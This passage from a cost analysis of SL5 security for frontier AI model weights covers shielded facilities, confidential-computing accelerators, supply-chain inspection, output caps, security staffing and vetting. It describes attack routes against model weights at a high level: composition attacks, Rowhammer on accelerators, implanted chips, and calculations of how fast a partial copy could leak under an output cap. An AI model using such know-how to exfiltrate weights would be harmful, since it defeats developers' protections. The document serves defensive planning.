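| One site of 20 MW | $319,000 | $220,000 | $539,000 | $11 million |
| One site of 100 MW | $64,000 | $215,000 | $279,000 | $28 million |
| One site of 500 MW | $13,000 | $215,000 | $228,000 | $114 million |
| Five sites of 100 MW | $64,000 | $215,000 | $279,000 | $139 million |
| Twenty-five sites of 20 MW | $319,000 | $220,000 | $539,000 | $270 million |

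A site's cost per megawatt roughly halves as it grows from 20 to 100 megawatts, but falls only another 18% from 100 to 500. A developer that splits 500 megawatts among five sites loses that 18% saving, and one that splits it among 25 pays more than double what a single site would cost. In the cost function, then, only the first column belongs to g, the cost of each site. The construction premium behaves much more like c, the cost that rises with every dollar of computing.

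Small developers could avoid some site costs by sharing a site. DoD urges planners to merge several SCIFs in one facility into a single secure space with separate compartments, because this reduces the cost of infrastructure, electronic security, accreditation and upkeep. Two AI developers might likewise rent compartments behind one perimeter, though each would have to trust the other's staff, or at least the landlord's guards.

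### One enclave, one facility

The single-facility rule applies to each weight enclave, so a developer may have several enclaves in different cities, each with its own copy of the weights. But Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers out of an enclave to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a case of drives carried by a courier.

This causes little trouble when the sites do separate jobs. One site can train the next model while another runs the current one, so the weights need to move between sites only when a new version is ready. Experiments that don't need direct access to protected weights can run outside the enclaves, elsewhere on the SL5 network. The machines that run them still need a Red Zone, but not necessarily shielded racks.

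Training one model across two sites is much harder. In a common method, each site processes different data, and the sites then combine their changes to the weights, known as gradients. For example, if a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, one uncompressed exchange is 2 terabytes, and an exchange every ten seconds needs a connection of 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. At the limit of 50 gigabytes a month in RAND's SL5 benchmark, a single exchange would take 40 months. A daily courier could easily carry 2 terabytes, but the sites would then combine their work once a day instead of 8,640 times.

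Compression and less frequent exchanges would narrow that gap, but it is uncertain how far they can go without harming the model. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and improves based on the scores it receives. This kind of training may tolerate delay better because much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can make on its own for a while.

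The possible loss is large because computing is expensive. Suppose a developer has two 500-megawatt sites, and each megawatt represents $10 million of computing a year. If the courier arrangement made the combined run 20% less productive, the developer would lose the equivalent of $2 billion a year. The secure buildings and guards at the two sites would cost about $228 million, based on the figures in the table above. The developer could instead keep its largest run on one site, with half the computing, or look for a single location with 1,000 megawatts of power, which might take years to obtain.

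A small developer whose largest run fits in one building loses nothing from the rule. The burden falls on developers that have outgrown the largest site they can get, which reduces the usual advantage of size. This burden would shrink if engineers could show that fast encrypted links between enclaves are safe against state attackers.

### Building security in, or adding it later

IAPS prefers building security in from the start, while Strategic Solutions Unlimited says that fitting out an existing building is typically the cheapest way to get a SCIF. A worked example from DoD shows how they can both be right. In it, altering a 40,600-square-foot office in Virginia, with most of the interior and the electrical and mechanical systems replaced, costs $395.65 per square foot. The same new work would cost $286.20 per square foot as part of a new building, so doing it later costs 38% more. The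 difference comes from tearing out the old systems and from a 15% surcharge for awkward working conditions, such as dust protection and shift work. But a complete new building would cost about $603 per square foot, so the alteration is still cheaper.

For a developer that is about to build anyway, the relevant figure is the 38%, which adds $123 million to the $323 million premium for the 100-megawatt site. The 38% is for offices, and a working data centre is probably harder to alter because an unbroken shield has to run beneath racks, pipes and cables that are already in place.

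The developer also loses the use of its chips during the work. At $10 million of computing per megawatt a year, closing a 100-megawatt site for three months costs $250 million, about twice the extra construction cost. The developer could reduce that loss by doing the work when it upgrades to a new generation of chips. DoD also asks for information about stray signals during planning, to minimise costly changes. A developer unsure whether it will need SL5 could therefore build the shielding into the floor and walls now, and put off the shielded racks and the guards until it decides.

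## Which hardware and software costs are paid once, and which on every chip?

A shielded building does little against an attacker who has taken over a server inside it. A chip needs readable weights to run a model, and on an ordinary system the server's main processor can read them too. Hiding the weights from the rest of the server requires new chip features and a much smaller set of trusted software. The design work is paid for once, and a chip vendor can spread its share of that cost over all its customers. The costs of protecting and inspecting the chips, and of losing some of their speed, grow with every chip a developer adds.

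### How a chip can use weights that the server cannot read

Frontier models run on accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Each sits in a server under the control of an ordinary processor, called the host. Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data protected during processing, even from the machine's operator. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even when an attacker fully controls the host. Their design works like this:

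1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which lets the chip prove its identity.
2. At start-up, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware (its built-in software), rejects anything unsigned and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record and sends it to the system that holds the weights. That system releases them only to a genuine chip running approved firmware. This check is called attestation.
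4. The weights arrive in encrypted form. The chip blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory, and only then decrypts them.
5. The chip runs only code that carries an approved signature.
6. When a model spans several chips, they check one another's identity and encrypt everything they exchange.
7. The chip encrypts its results before it lets the host back into that memory, so only permitted output leaves in readable form, and only at its destination.

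The weights are still readable inside the chip during step 5, so an attacker who can open the chip and probe its circuits might copy them, however well they are encrypted outside it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection around the computing cores and the accelerator's memory as well as the stored keys. A chip that detects tampering might, for example, erase its sensitive data.

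### What current accelerators lack

Vendors already sell some of this protection, but Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in it. On Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia accelerators, memory isolation and code checking depend on a secure area in the host's processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the accelerator. Vendors also don't design their products to withstand physical attacks, although a state may well be able to bribe a technician or intercept a delivery.

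The remaining gap is the composition attack, in which an attacker combines approved operations to do something nobody approved. In RAND's example, a program can repeatedly call a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight until it has all of them. Even a function that returns only a score can leak the weights if the user may choose how to calculate it.

These findings date from March 2026 and rely on Nvidia documents from 2023 and 2025. A newer chip may do better, but faster encryption alone would not be enough. The chip would also have to control access to its own memory, its maker would have to design it to resist physical attack, and something would have to stop harmful sequences of approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether accelerators that meet their requirements will arrive in time. In more recent research, Guo and Tomlinson report that Rowhammer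 attacks, which corrupt data by exploiting weaknesses in memory chips, can work on AI accelerators and badly reduce a model's accuracy. They also warn that an accelerator that does not clear its memory properly may leave sensitive data for the next user to read.

Two promising ways to stop composition attacks put the cost on different parties. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, and the host's processor need not be trusted. A vendor would have to build this in. The other way is to allow only a few large, combined operations that have been verified in advance. A developer can do this without the vendor's help, but has to write and verify the operations itself. It is not yet known whether either method suits training, fine-tuning or research into a model's inner workings.

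### Who pays for the design

Designing security features into a chip costs the vendor roughly the same whether it sells a thousand chips or five million. But the vendor recovers that cost through the price of each chip, so a developer that buys ten times as many chips pays ten times as much towards the design.

Suppose the security design costs $500 million and the vendor spreads the cost over five million chips, adding $100 to the price of each. Suppose also that a chip costs $50,000 over a five-year life, including its share of the server, building and electricity. A developer that commissions its own secure chip for the same $500 million pays it all itself. The table's percentages are shares of the chips' lifetime cost.

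| Chips the developer uses | Design cost through a vendor's price | Design cost of its own chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10 million (0.2%) | $500 million (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million (0.2%) | $500 million (1%) |

Buying from a vendor is cheaper for both developers and removes the larger one's advantage, since size matters only when a developer commissions its own design. Some large developers may do that anyway for other reasons. Guo and Tomlinson observe that model developers are increasingly designing their own chips, and Google has its own line of accelerators. Such a company would pay extra only to add security to a chip it was already going to design.

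The vendor route works only if enough customers want the feature. Enough probably want ordinary confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, reports that businesses and governments increasingly ask for proof that an AI provider's own staff cannot read their data. Far fewer customers need a chip that can resist attack in a state's laboratory. If the vendor sold only 500,000 hardened chips, the same $500 million would add $1,000 to each, or 2% of its lifetime cost. The vendor might also decide that the market is too small to serve, and a small developer would have little power to change that decision.

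### A smaller body of trusted software

Protected hardware is of little use if the approved code has many vulnerabilities. AI developers normally use a lot of code they did not write, including the layers of drivers, general AI libraries and large-scale training tools that Guo and Tomlinson describe. In December 2022, attackers exploited this dependence by getting a malicious package into the supply chain of PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI libraries.

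Starting at SL3, RAND recommends that the code that touches the weights offer only simple forms of access and rely on as little outside code as possible. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work inside, don't meet this standard because they give the user full access to the weights. Replacing these tools is mostly a fixed cost, because a safe debugging tool costs about the same to write for fifty researchers as for five thousand.

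Reviewing the code that researchers write with those tools costs more as research grows. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming inside a weight enclave and require developers to test and sign every program before it enters. As an illustration, if each review took ten hours at $100 an hour, 5,000 programs a year would cost $5 million, and 50,000 would cost $50 million. Experiments outside the enclaves can skip the full human review, which limits the cost.

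Formal verification could replace some testing with mathematical proof, for example that no sequence of permitted commands can make a chip output its weights. Gekker and colleagues think this is probably impractical for ordinary processors, which have billions of transistors and complex designs, but more feasible for a simple, single-purpose device. One proof covers every identical copy, so the cost is fixed, but it can recur because a change to the chip or its code may invalidate the proof. A $30 million proof that stayed valid for five years would cost $6 million a year before interest. If new chip generations required a new proof every two years, the cost would be $15 million a year.

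Developers could also share some of this work. There is no common standard for attestation, so a developer that uses accelerators and processors from different makers needs a different method to check each maker's evidence. Gekker and colleagues propose common formats and open tools for attestation and for managing encryption keys.

### Testing a sample or inspecting every chip

Accelerators and servers pass through many hands before they reach a data centre. Guo and Tomlinson describe this supply chain as concentrated, poorly secured and under pressure from strong demand to innovate quickly, and they warn that states may plant backdoors in it. Thiergart and colleagues propose two kinds of check against this threat, whose costs grow very differently.

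Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of accelerators. It checks that the host really cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. This is good at finding faults that affect many chips. If 1% of the chips are faulty, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number is almost the same for an order of 10,000 as for one of a million, because the chance of missing every faulty chip in a random sample of n is about

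(1 − 0.01)^n,

which does not depend on the size of the order. Sample testing is therefore close to a fixed cost for each delivery or chip model.

A careful attacker of the kind SL5 is meant to stop would tamper with only a few chips, so the number of chips the developer has to test would grow in proportion to the order. If 10 chips in an order of 100,000 contain an implant, the developer would have to test about 26% of the order, or 26,000 chips, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10 in the sample. With 10 altered chips in an order of a million, it would still have to test about 26%, or 260,000 chips. Finding one altered chip would also not reveal the other nine.

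This helps explain why Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection of critical components before first use and at intervals afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. If accelerators count as critical components, every chip adds to the cost. Spending would also continue after the data centre opens, because replacements for failed chips would need inspection too. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a developer with 100,000 of them would have to inspect about 14 replacements a day, and one with a million about 137.

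Tamper protection and the circuits that encrypt links between chips also have a cost per unit, on top of the one-off cost of designing them. No public price exists for the combination of inspection, tamper protection and link encryption that SL5 requires. For illustration, $1,000 per chip would be 2% of the $50,000 lifetime cost assumed above. The percentage might be somewhat lower for large developers, which may get bulk discounts and could automate their inspections.

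Managing suppliers costs less per chip as orders grow. The draft calls for developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Ordering ten times as many chips from the same vendor adds little to this work. A developer that uses several vendors to avoid depending on one has to repeat much of the work for each.

### The price of lost speed

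Encryption and security checks can slow down an accelerator, and the lost computing may cost more than the protective hardware. But the size of the loss is uncertain. Gekker and colleagues list benchmarking confidential AI computing across different chips, models and workloads as work still to be done, and neither the SL5 draft nor Guo and Tomlinson give a slowdown figure.

The slowdown from encryption on one chip running a finished model would be a poor guide to the slowdown in a large training run. Once the weights are loaded, the single chip mainly exchanges short pieces of text with the outside, so there is little to encrypt. In a large training run, thousands of chips frequently exchange changes to the weights, and SL5 would require them to encrypt all of that traffic. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, of which chips spend three waiting for data from other chips. If encryption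 makes these transfers take 20% longer, the step takes 10.6 seconds, or 6% longer. For a single chip that spends only 0.1 of every ten seconds on transfers, the same encryption adds 0.2% to the total time.

Measurements of training would therefore matter most for a developer's budget, but Gekker and colleagues find that current efforts focus on running finished models, including the projects they mention by Microsoft with OpenAI and by Amazon with Anthropic. They suggest secure designs for training as one area for future work.

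Until such measurements exist, any percentage for a whole developer is an assumption. If the slowdown is 5%, a developer with $1 billion of computing a year loses $50 million worth, and one with $10 billion loses $500 million worth. This share does not fall as the developer grows, and it could rise if larger developers train on more chips at once and those chips spend more of their time exchanging data. Making up a 5% loss in full takes about 5.3% more computing (1/0.95 − 1), because the additional chips are slower too.

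The following table combines this loss with the other costs, except for the review of researchers' code. It assumes that the developer buys its chips from a vendor, spends 2% of its computing budget on protecting and inspecting them, and spends $200 million every five years on its own trusted software and proofs. All amounts are illustrative.

| Yearly cost | $1 billion of computing | $10 billion of computing |
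|---|---|---|
| Trusted software and proofs | $40 million (4%) | $40 million (0.4%) |
| Protecting and inspecting chips | $20 million (2%) | $200 million (2%) |
| Lost speed | $50 million (5%) | $500 million (5%) |
| Total | $110 million (11%) | $740 million (7.4%) |

The larger developer pays a third less per dollar of computing, entirely because the software cost is fixed. Further growth would bring little benefit, since the total can't fall below 7%. A better chip that halved the slowdown would save the larger developer $250 million a year, more than six times its software bill, but would save the smaller one only $25 million. A large developer therefore has much more reason to pay engineers to reduce the slowdown, so its percentage may end up lower in practice.

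### Limits on what can leave

A developer can also protect weights by limiting outbound data so tightly that the weights cannot get out. In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, hardware at the edge of each weight enclave enforces the limit, so it holds even if nobody notices an attack. They have not yet decided how much data the limit should allow.

At SL3, one way RAND gives to let researchers run their own code on the weights is to keep total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. Its example server sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.

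A compressed or partial copy would leak much sooner than the whole file. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a thief who exploits both facts needs only a sixteenth of the file. The time he needs is

share of the file needed ÷ share allowed out per year.

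At 1% a year, the full file would take 100 years to leak, but a sixteenth of it would take just over six years. At an illustrative 5% a year, the full file would take 20 years and a sixteenth would take 15 months. A 5% cap might therefore fail to protect a model while it is still valuable.

Designing and validating the limiter is a fixed cost. The hardware is a step cost, because each new enclave needs its own. RAND expects that developers may also need new software to help researchers communicate efficiently and avoid accidentally using up their allowance. That software is also a fixed cost.

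The cap is more inconvenient for developers with more researchers, because the safe amount of output depends on the size of the model and everyone has to share it. A cap of 1% a year on a one-terabyte model allows 10 gigabytes, which gives 50 researchers 200 megabytes each, or 500 researchers 20 megabytes each. Opening more enclaves with the same weights wouldn't help, since a thief with access to several could take a different part of the file from each. RAND also suggests a more generous quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Attackers who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, so a large developer could not keep adding accounts as it hired.

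A cap this tight is also too small for selling access to a popular model. At about four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes a year is 2.5 billion tokens, and a service producing a trillion tokens a year would need 400 times as much. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and that developers will otherwise need different controls. For internal research, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a plan for an experiment that less capable models can carry out elsewhere. At SL3, RAND would let customers use the model through an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. The safety of that interface depends on careful review of the code rather than on a cap on total output.

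### A device that never releases the weights

The most ambitious proposal, one of RAND's SL5 options, is a device that runs the model but can never output the weights. Gekker and colleagues now describe a possible design, which they call a secure weight module. It would have no operating system and would accept only the commands needed to run a model. One area of memory would hold the weights and accept them only once. Inputs and results would use a separate area, and fixed connections would keep weight data from reaching it. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected.

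The module's main attraction is its simplicity. Even the best current confidential-computing systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would replace them with a single device, perhaps simple enough to verify formally.

The module would also take a long time to build. Existing tamper-resistant boxes for cryptographic keys contain fairly simple chips, whereas this one would need something close to a full AI accelerator. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. If work started in early 2026, this part alone would be finished between the second half of 2027 and early 2030. The complete module is probably several years from production, so it could easily miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

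Its speed is just as uncertain. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%, but they expect the accelerator's design to limit performance more than the security features do. That is a serious commercial problem, because the device would have to compete with the fastest chips on the market. At the same price and half the speed, it would double the cost of any computing that developers moved onto it.

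Even a perfect module would leave two problems unsolved. It could not be used for training, because its memory accepts weights only once and training changes them at every step, so developers would still have to protect their training chips in some other way. An attacker could also collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. The module might limit this by revealing less about each answer or adding a little noise, but Gekker and colleagues consider imitation an open problem for many uses.

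The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities, and confidential computing fourth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The cost-effectiveness ranking is weak evidence about price, since it was based on difficulty and coordination as well as money, and areas that others were already working on scored lower. It does suggest the experts expected both to be hard to carry out.

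The module would also be expensive for any one developer to commission, because the design cost would be spread over a small number of devices. Only the most sensitive models would need it, and only for the part of the computing that runs them. If the design cost $1 billion, it would add $50,000 per device across 20,000 devices, or $5,000 across 200,000, before manufacturing costs.

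## How many security specialists does a developer need?

A developer needs people to review its researchers' programs, test its chips and respond to alarms. RAND's 2024 benchmarks imply that a developer aiming for SL4 needs about 100 security staff if it has up to 2,000 employees, or 5% of its workforce if it has more. The team is therefore a fixed cost for a small developer but grows with headcount at a large one. RAND gives no number for SL5, where much of the extra work depends on how much hardware and how many different systems the developer has.

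### From one person to a hundred

At SL1, RAND allows the security team to be a single person who can contain a simple breach and check the logs afterwards. At SL2, a qualified team must be on call day and night, but it can be an outside firm. RAND's requirements for the upper levels are more specific:

- SL3 needs at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. At least one must have hands-on experience of the operations of capable states, in either attack or defence.
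- SL4 needs about 100 people or more. At least ten must have that hands-on experience, and a "significant number" must be able to find zero-days of global importance.
- SL5 adds a dedicated team of top specialists who search for zero-days and other flaws that could expose the weights. RAND does not give its size.

RAND's summary of the 2026 framework for SL3 gives the number of controls and attack methods but not the number of staff, so the calculations here use the 2024 staffing figures.

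RAND does not repeat the 5% at SL4. But each level includes the measures from the levels below it, so a developer at SL4 would still have to meet the SL3 requirement. For a developer with H employees, the minimum team would then be:

- SL3: max(24, 0.05 × H)
- SL4: max(100, 0.05 × H)

The SL4 formula is an inference, not a rule that RAND states. Under the two formulas, a developer needs at least 24 security specialists for SL3 and 100 for SL4, or 5% of headcount if that is larger. The 5% share becomes larger above 480 employees for SL3 (24 / 0.05) and 2,000 for SL4 (100 / 0.05).

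| Employees, including security staff | SL3 team | Share of staff | SL4 team | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 12% | 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 25 | 5% | 100 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 400 | 5% |

At SL4, half of the 200-person developer's employees would be security specialists. The ten people with experience of state operations would alone make up 5% of its staff.

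It seems odd that the two larger developers need no more people for SL4 than for SL3, since RAND lists the SL4 figure under the heading of increased capacity compared with SL3. RAND may have had smaller developers in mind when it chose 100 as the SL4 minimum, or it may expect large ones to go well above 5%. For the smallest developers, the SL4 minimum is about four times the SL3 minimum. If the percentage rose by the same factor, it would be 21%, or nearly 1,700 people at a developer with 8,000 employees. RAND doesn't propose anything like that, but the SL4 formula may be too low for large developers.

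It is also unclear whether the 5% should apply to the developer or to its parent company when the parent is much larger. An AI laboratory with 2,000 staff inside a company of 100,000 would need 100 specialists if the 5% applied to the laboratory, and 5,000 if it applied to the whole company. The smaller number makes sense if the laboratory runs separate networks. If it shares email and login systems with its parent, an attacker could get in through an employee who has nothing to do with AI.

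### What the team costs

RAND does not estimate the team's cost, so the figures here are assumptions. An ordinary member costs $400,000 a year, made up of $300,000 in pay (including bonuses and shares) and $100,000 in overheads such as payroll taxes, benefits, recruitment, equipment and office space. Someone with experience of state operations, or with the skill to find major zero-days, costs $1 million in total. The SL3 team has one of these rarer specialists and the SL4 team has 20, ten of each kind.

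| Employees | SL3 team, per year | SL4 team, per year | SL4 team, per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $10 million | $52 million | $260,000 |
| 500 | $11 million | $52 million | $104,000 |
| 2,000 | $41 million | $52 million | $26,000 |
| 8,000 | $161 million | $172 million | $21,500 |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 costs the smallest developer an extra $42 million a year but the largest $11 million. This is because the largest already has 400 security staff and only has to replace 19 of them with rarer specialists. Different salaries would change all these amounts, but not the threshold of 2,000 employees.

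In the cost function, the SL4 team is part of F, the fixed cost, up to that threshold. Beyond it, every 100 new employees require five more specialists, which adds $20,000 per new employee to the yearly cost. This increase is part of h, the security cost per employee.

Rare specialists could become more expensive if several developers wanted them at once. Five developers at SL4 would need at least 50 people with hands-on experience of state operations, which a training course can't provide. Large developers could outbid small ones, so a small developer might have to pay more for the ten people it needs, or might not find them at all.

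### Finding flaws before an attacker does

RAND models the SL5 team on Project Zero, a Google group that looks for zero-days, but the SL5 team would focus on protecting weights. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet connections, and expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time.

The work of securing a developer's software depends on how many different programs it runs, not how many machines run them. A flaw in the code that controls access to the weights is the same whether that code runs on one server or ten thousand. If 20 specialists could cover all the software, at $1 million each per year, they would cost $20 million annually regardless of the developer's size.

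Small developers get some of this work for free. When OpenSSL's maintainers fix a reported flaw, every user who installs the update is safer. SL5 reduces this benefit because nobody else has a reason to check code that only one developer uses, and RAND wants all software at that level to come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community.

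### Hiring people to attack

Red-teaming means having skilled attackers test the defences. At SL2, RAND requires an accredited outside organisation to review the system and try to break in. At SL3, the outside team must be elite and well funded, and it gets the system's design, its code and employee credentials so it can also act as an insider. At SL4, the team needs a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

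SL4 also adds tests from the inside. One team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out. Software in the same protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet, and these attempts should always fail.

More independent layers of defence require more testing, because RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately and treats the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. If ten testers each spend ten working days on a layer, at $4,000 per tester per day, testing that layer costs $400,000. A full round then costs $0.8 million for the two layers at SL3, $1.6 million for the four at SL4 and $3.2 million for the eight at SL5.

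For a developer with several sites, the cost of testing depends mostly on how similar the sites are. If five SL5 sites share one design, the developer can test the design once and then check each building for $300,000, so a round of testing costs $4.7 million. If all five sites have different designs, the round costs $17.5 million. A large developer may therefore save little on testing from its size if it uses several kinds of chip or rents space from several data-centre companies.

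Outside testers also take up the developer's own staff time. Thiergart and colleagues require anyone in a Red Zone without the highest level of vetting, including vendors, to be escorted continuously by someone who has it. A full SL5 round in this example takes 800 tester-days. If all of it happened in Red Zones and one escort could watch two testers, the developer would need 400 escort-days, nearly two people's work for a year.

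### Responding at any hour

RAND's requirement for round-the-clock response at SL2 is fairly cheap to meet, because people on call can sleep until something happens. A rota of existing staff may be enough. Having analysts awake and watching is much more expensive, because filling one post around the clock takes about five people, as it does for guards. Keeping two analysts on duty at all times would take about ten people and cost $4 million a year at the pay assumed above. Those ten would make up about 40% of a 24-person team but only 10% of a 100-person team.

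Constant monitoring becomes hard to avoid at SL4. RAND wants the monitoring system to match every communication with the protected weights to one of a small set of well-understood activities. Any communication that doesn't match raises an alert, which somebody has to investigate and classify as harmless or a breach.

The number of analysts needed depends on the number of systems. Suppose each system produces 40 unexplained alerts a day and each alert takes half an hour to investigate, for a total of 20 hours of work. Two analysts on duty around the clock provide 48 hours a day, which is enough for two systems but not three, so the cost of analysts rises in steps as systems are added. But once analysts have explained a harmless activity, they can add it to the permitted set, which identical systems can share. Alerts should therefore become rarer on a system that does the same job every day,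 but stay common where researchers keep trying new things.

A small developer at SL2 can pay an outside firm to cover nights and weekends, but it loses this cheap option as it moves up the levels. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, so the firm could not watch it remotely. The firm would have to station vetted people on site, or the developer would have to employ its own night shift.

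The draft also requires an insider-threat team that coordinates information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. Even a developer with 200 employees needs all five kinds of expertise, though some of the specialists could do the work part-time.

### What developers reveal about their teams

VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that when Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, led "a small team" covering everything from data security to physical security. At a company of that size, RAND's SL3 benchmark would require 24 people, or 8% of staff, and SL4 would require a third. VentureBeat's description doesn't show how close Anthropic was to either benchmark.

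The reported rating of OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 is more recent but no more precise. It would imply that roughly one employee in twenty works on security if the people who made the rating applied RAND's staffing figure, but they may not have considered staffing.

Developers' published safety policies are another possible source, but a staffing target in one would be weak evidence of how many people actually work there, since a policy describes only what a company plans to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that vague commitments made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept them, and that some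 companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether the company had made its planned hires.

The policies are more useful for showing what makes a developer's security requirements rise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under the policy, a model that reaches certain capability thresholds triggers a stricter security standard. The standard depends on the model's capabilities rather than the company's headcount, which is another reason to expect much of the security team to be a fixed cost.

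### Is 5% a measure of need?

RAND doesn't show how it arrived at 5%, or at 24 or 100 people, so the figures are best treated as experts' rules of thumb. There is still some basis for using a percentage, because some security work grows with the number of employees. More employees mean more laptops to update, more accounts to manage and more people for an attacker to deceive.

Reviewing sensitive actions could require a figure near 5%. At SL3, RAND requires security staff to review any sensitive action before it goes ahead, such as a change to the code that controls access to the weights. If 100 researchers each made two requests for such actions a week, 48 weeks a year, and each request took an hour to review, the reviews would take 9,600 hours a year, which is enough work for about five reviewers.

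But RAND also limits how many people may have access to the weights, using fixed numbers rather than percentages. At SL3, no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. A developer that grew from 2,000 to 8,000 employees would have to add 300 security staff under the 5% rule, but the access limits would stay the same. The extra staff would mostly protect employees without access to the weights, which is still useful because an attacker can start with any employee and work towards the weights.

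At SL5, the number of specialists needed depends even less on total headcount, because the weights are on an isolated system with no network connection to, for example, a salesperson's laptop. If only 1,500 of the 8,000 employees used that system and the 5% applied only to them, the result would be 75 specialists, so the minimum of 100 would apply. A team of 100 would cost $52 million a year instead of $172 million. It would probably be too small if the developer also wanted to protect its research ideas, which many of the other employees may know.

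The 5% rule may also be far too low for a developer with few employees and many chips. At SL5, RAND wants someone to inspect every device on the isolated network meticulously and often, for example weekly, for drill holes, hidden bugs and replaced cables. Nobody may interact with the system alone, so each inspection probably takes two people. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, and each pair of inspectors spends only five minutes on a server. Weekly inspections would take about 108,000 working hours a year, which is the work of 60 full-time inspectors. A developer with a million accelerators would need 600.

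At $200,000 per inspector, inspection would cost the first developer $12 million a year and the second $120 million. Each amount is 1.2% of the developer's yearly computing cost, assuming, as before, $50,000 per chip over five years. Inspection is therefore part of c, the cost that rises with every dollar of computing. A developer with 500 employees and a million accelerators would need more inspectors than it has staff, while the SL4 formula would give it a security team of 100. Cameras and tamper-evident seals might sharply reduce the number of inspectors needed, but that number would still depend on the number of servers.

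## What does protection cost for each employee?

Besides paying a security team, a developer has to vet, monitor and provide secure desks for the staff an attacker might recruit. At US government prices, even thorough screening costs a few thousand dollars per person per year. Each desk costs far more, especially in a small office. The largest cost is probably researchers' lost time, which could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year at a developer with 1,000 researchers. A fixed limit on how many people may use the weights stops some of these costs from growing with headcount, but not the cost of desks or most of the lost time.

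### Who has to be checked

RAND rates bribing or persuading an employee as one of the more promising methods of attack. It estimates that crime syndicates have a 60–80% chance of success against a typical company, and that the most capable states have a chance above 80%. The attacker can pose as a business contact or a campaigner whose views the employee shares. A capable state can also train someone to apply for a job at the company, which RAND also gives a more than 80% chance of success.

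At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees. Those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. All staff learn how to report suspicious behaviour, which is cheap and may help a good deal. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL4 adds a stricter programme for people with direct access to the weights, modelled on the US programme for personnel who work with nuclear weapons.

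Thiergart and colleagues go further in their SL5 draft and assign every position to one of five tiers. All five use a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The obligations then build up:

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic company access) | New screening every 18 months, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
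| 2 | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | As for tier 1 |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel |
| 5 (custodians of the weights) | Interviews, new screening every 13 months, intensive monitoring | Restrictions after leaving the job |

The draft calls for rescreening its top tier less than half as often as RAND's SL3 list does, though the monitoring between screenings may make up for the longer gap.

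Two people must authorise any critical operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be in tier 5. Tier 5 is also the vetting level needed to enter Red Zones without an escort.

A developer whose researchers all work in Red Zones has to choose between hiring escorts for those below tier 5 and putting everyone in tier 5. Suppose 570 of the 600 people in a secure office are below tier 5 and one escort can watch ten of them. The developer then needs 57 escorts, who cost about $8.6 million a year at $150,000 each. Putting everyone in tier 5 would be cheaper, but that tier is meant for a small group of custodians.

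### What screening costs

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency screens staff for government departments. DCSA (2025) lists its prices for the year from 1 October 2026. These are the main ones for departments other than Defense:

| Service | Price per person |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 investigation, for low-risk posts | $197 |
| Tier 5 investigation, as for a Top Secret clearance | $5,890 |
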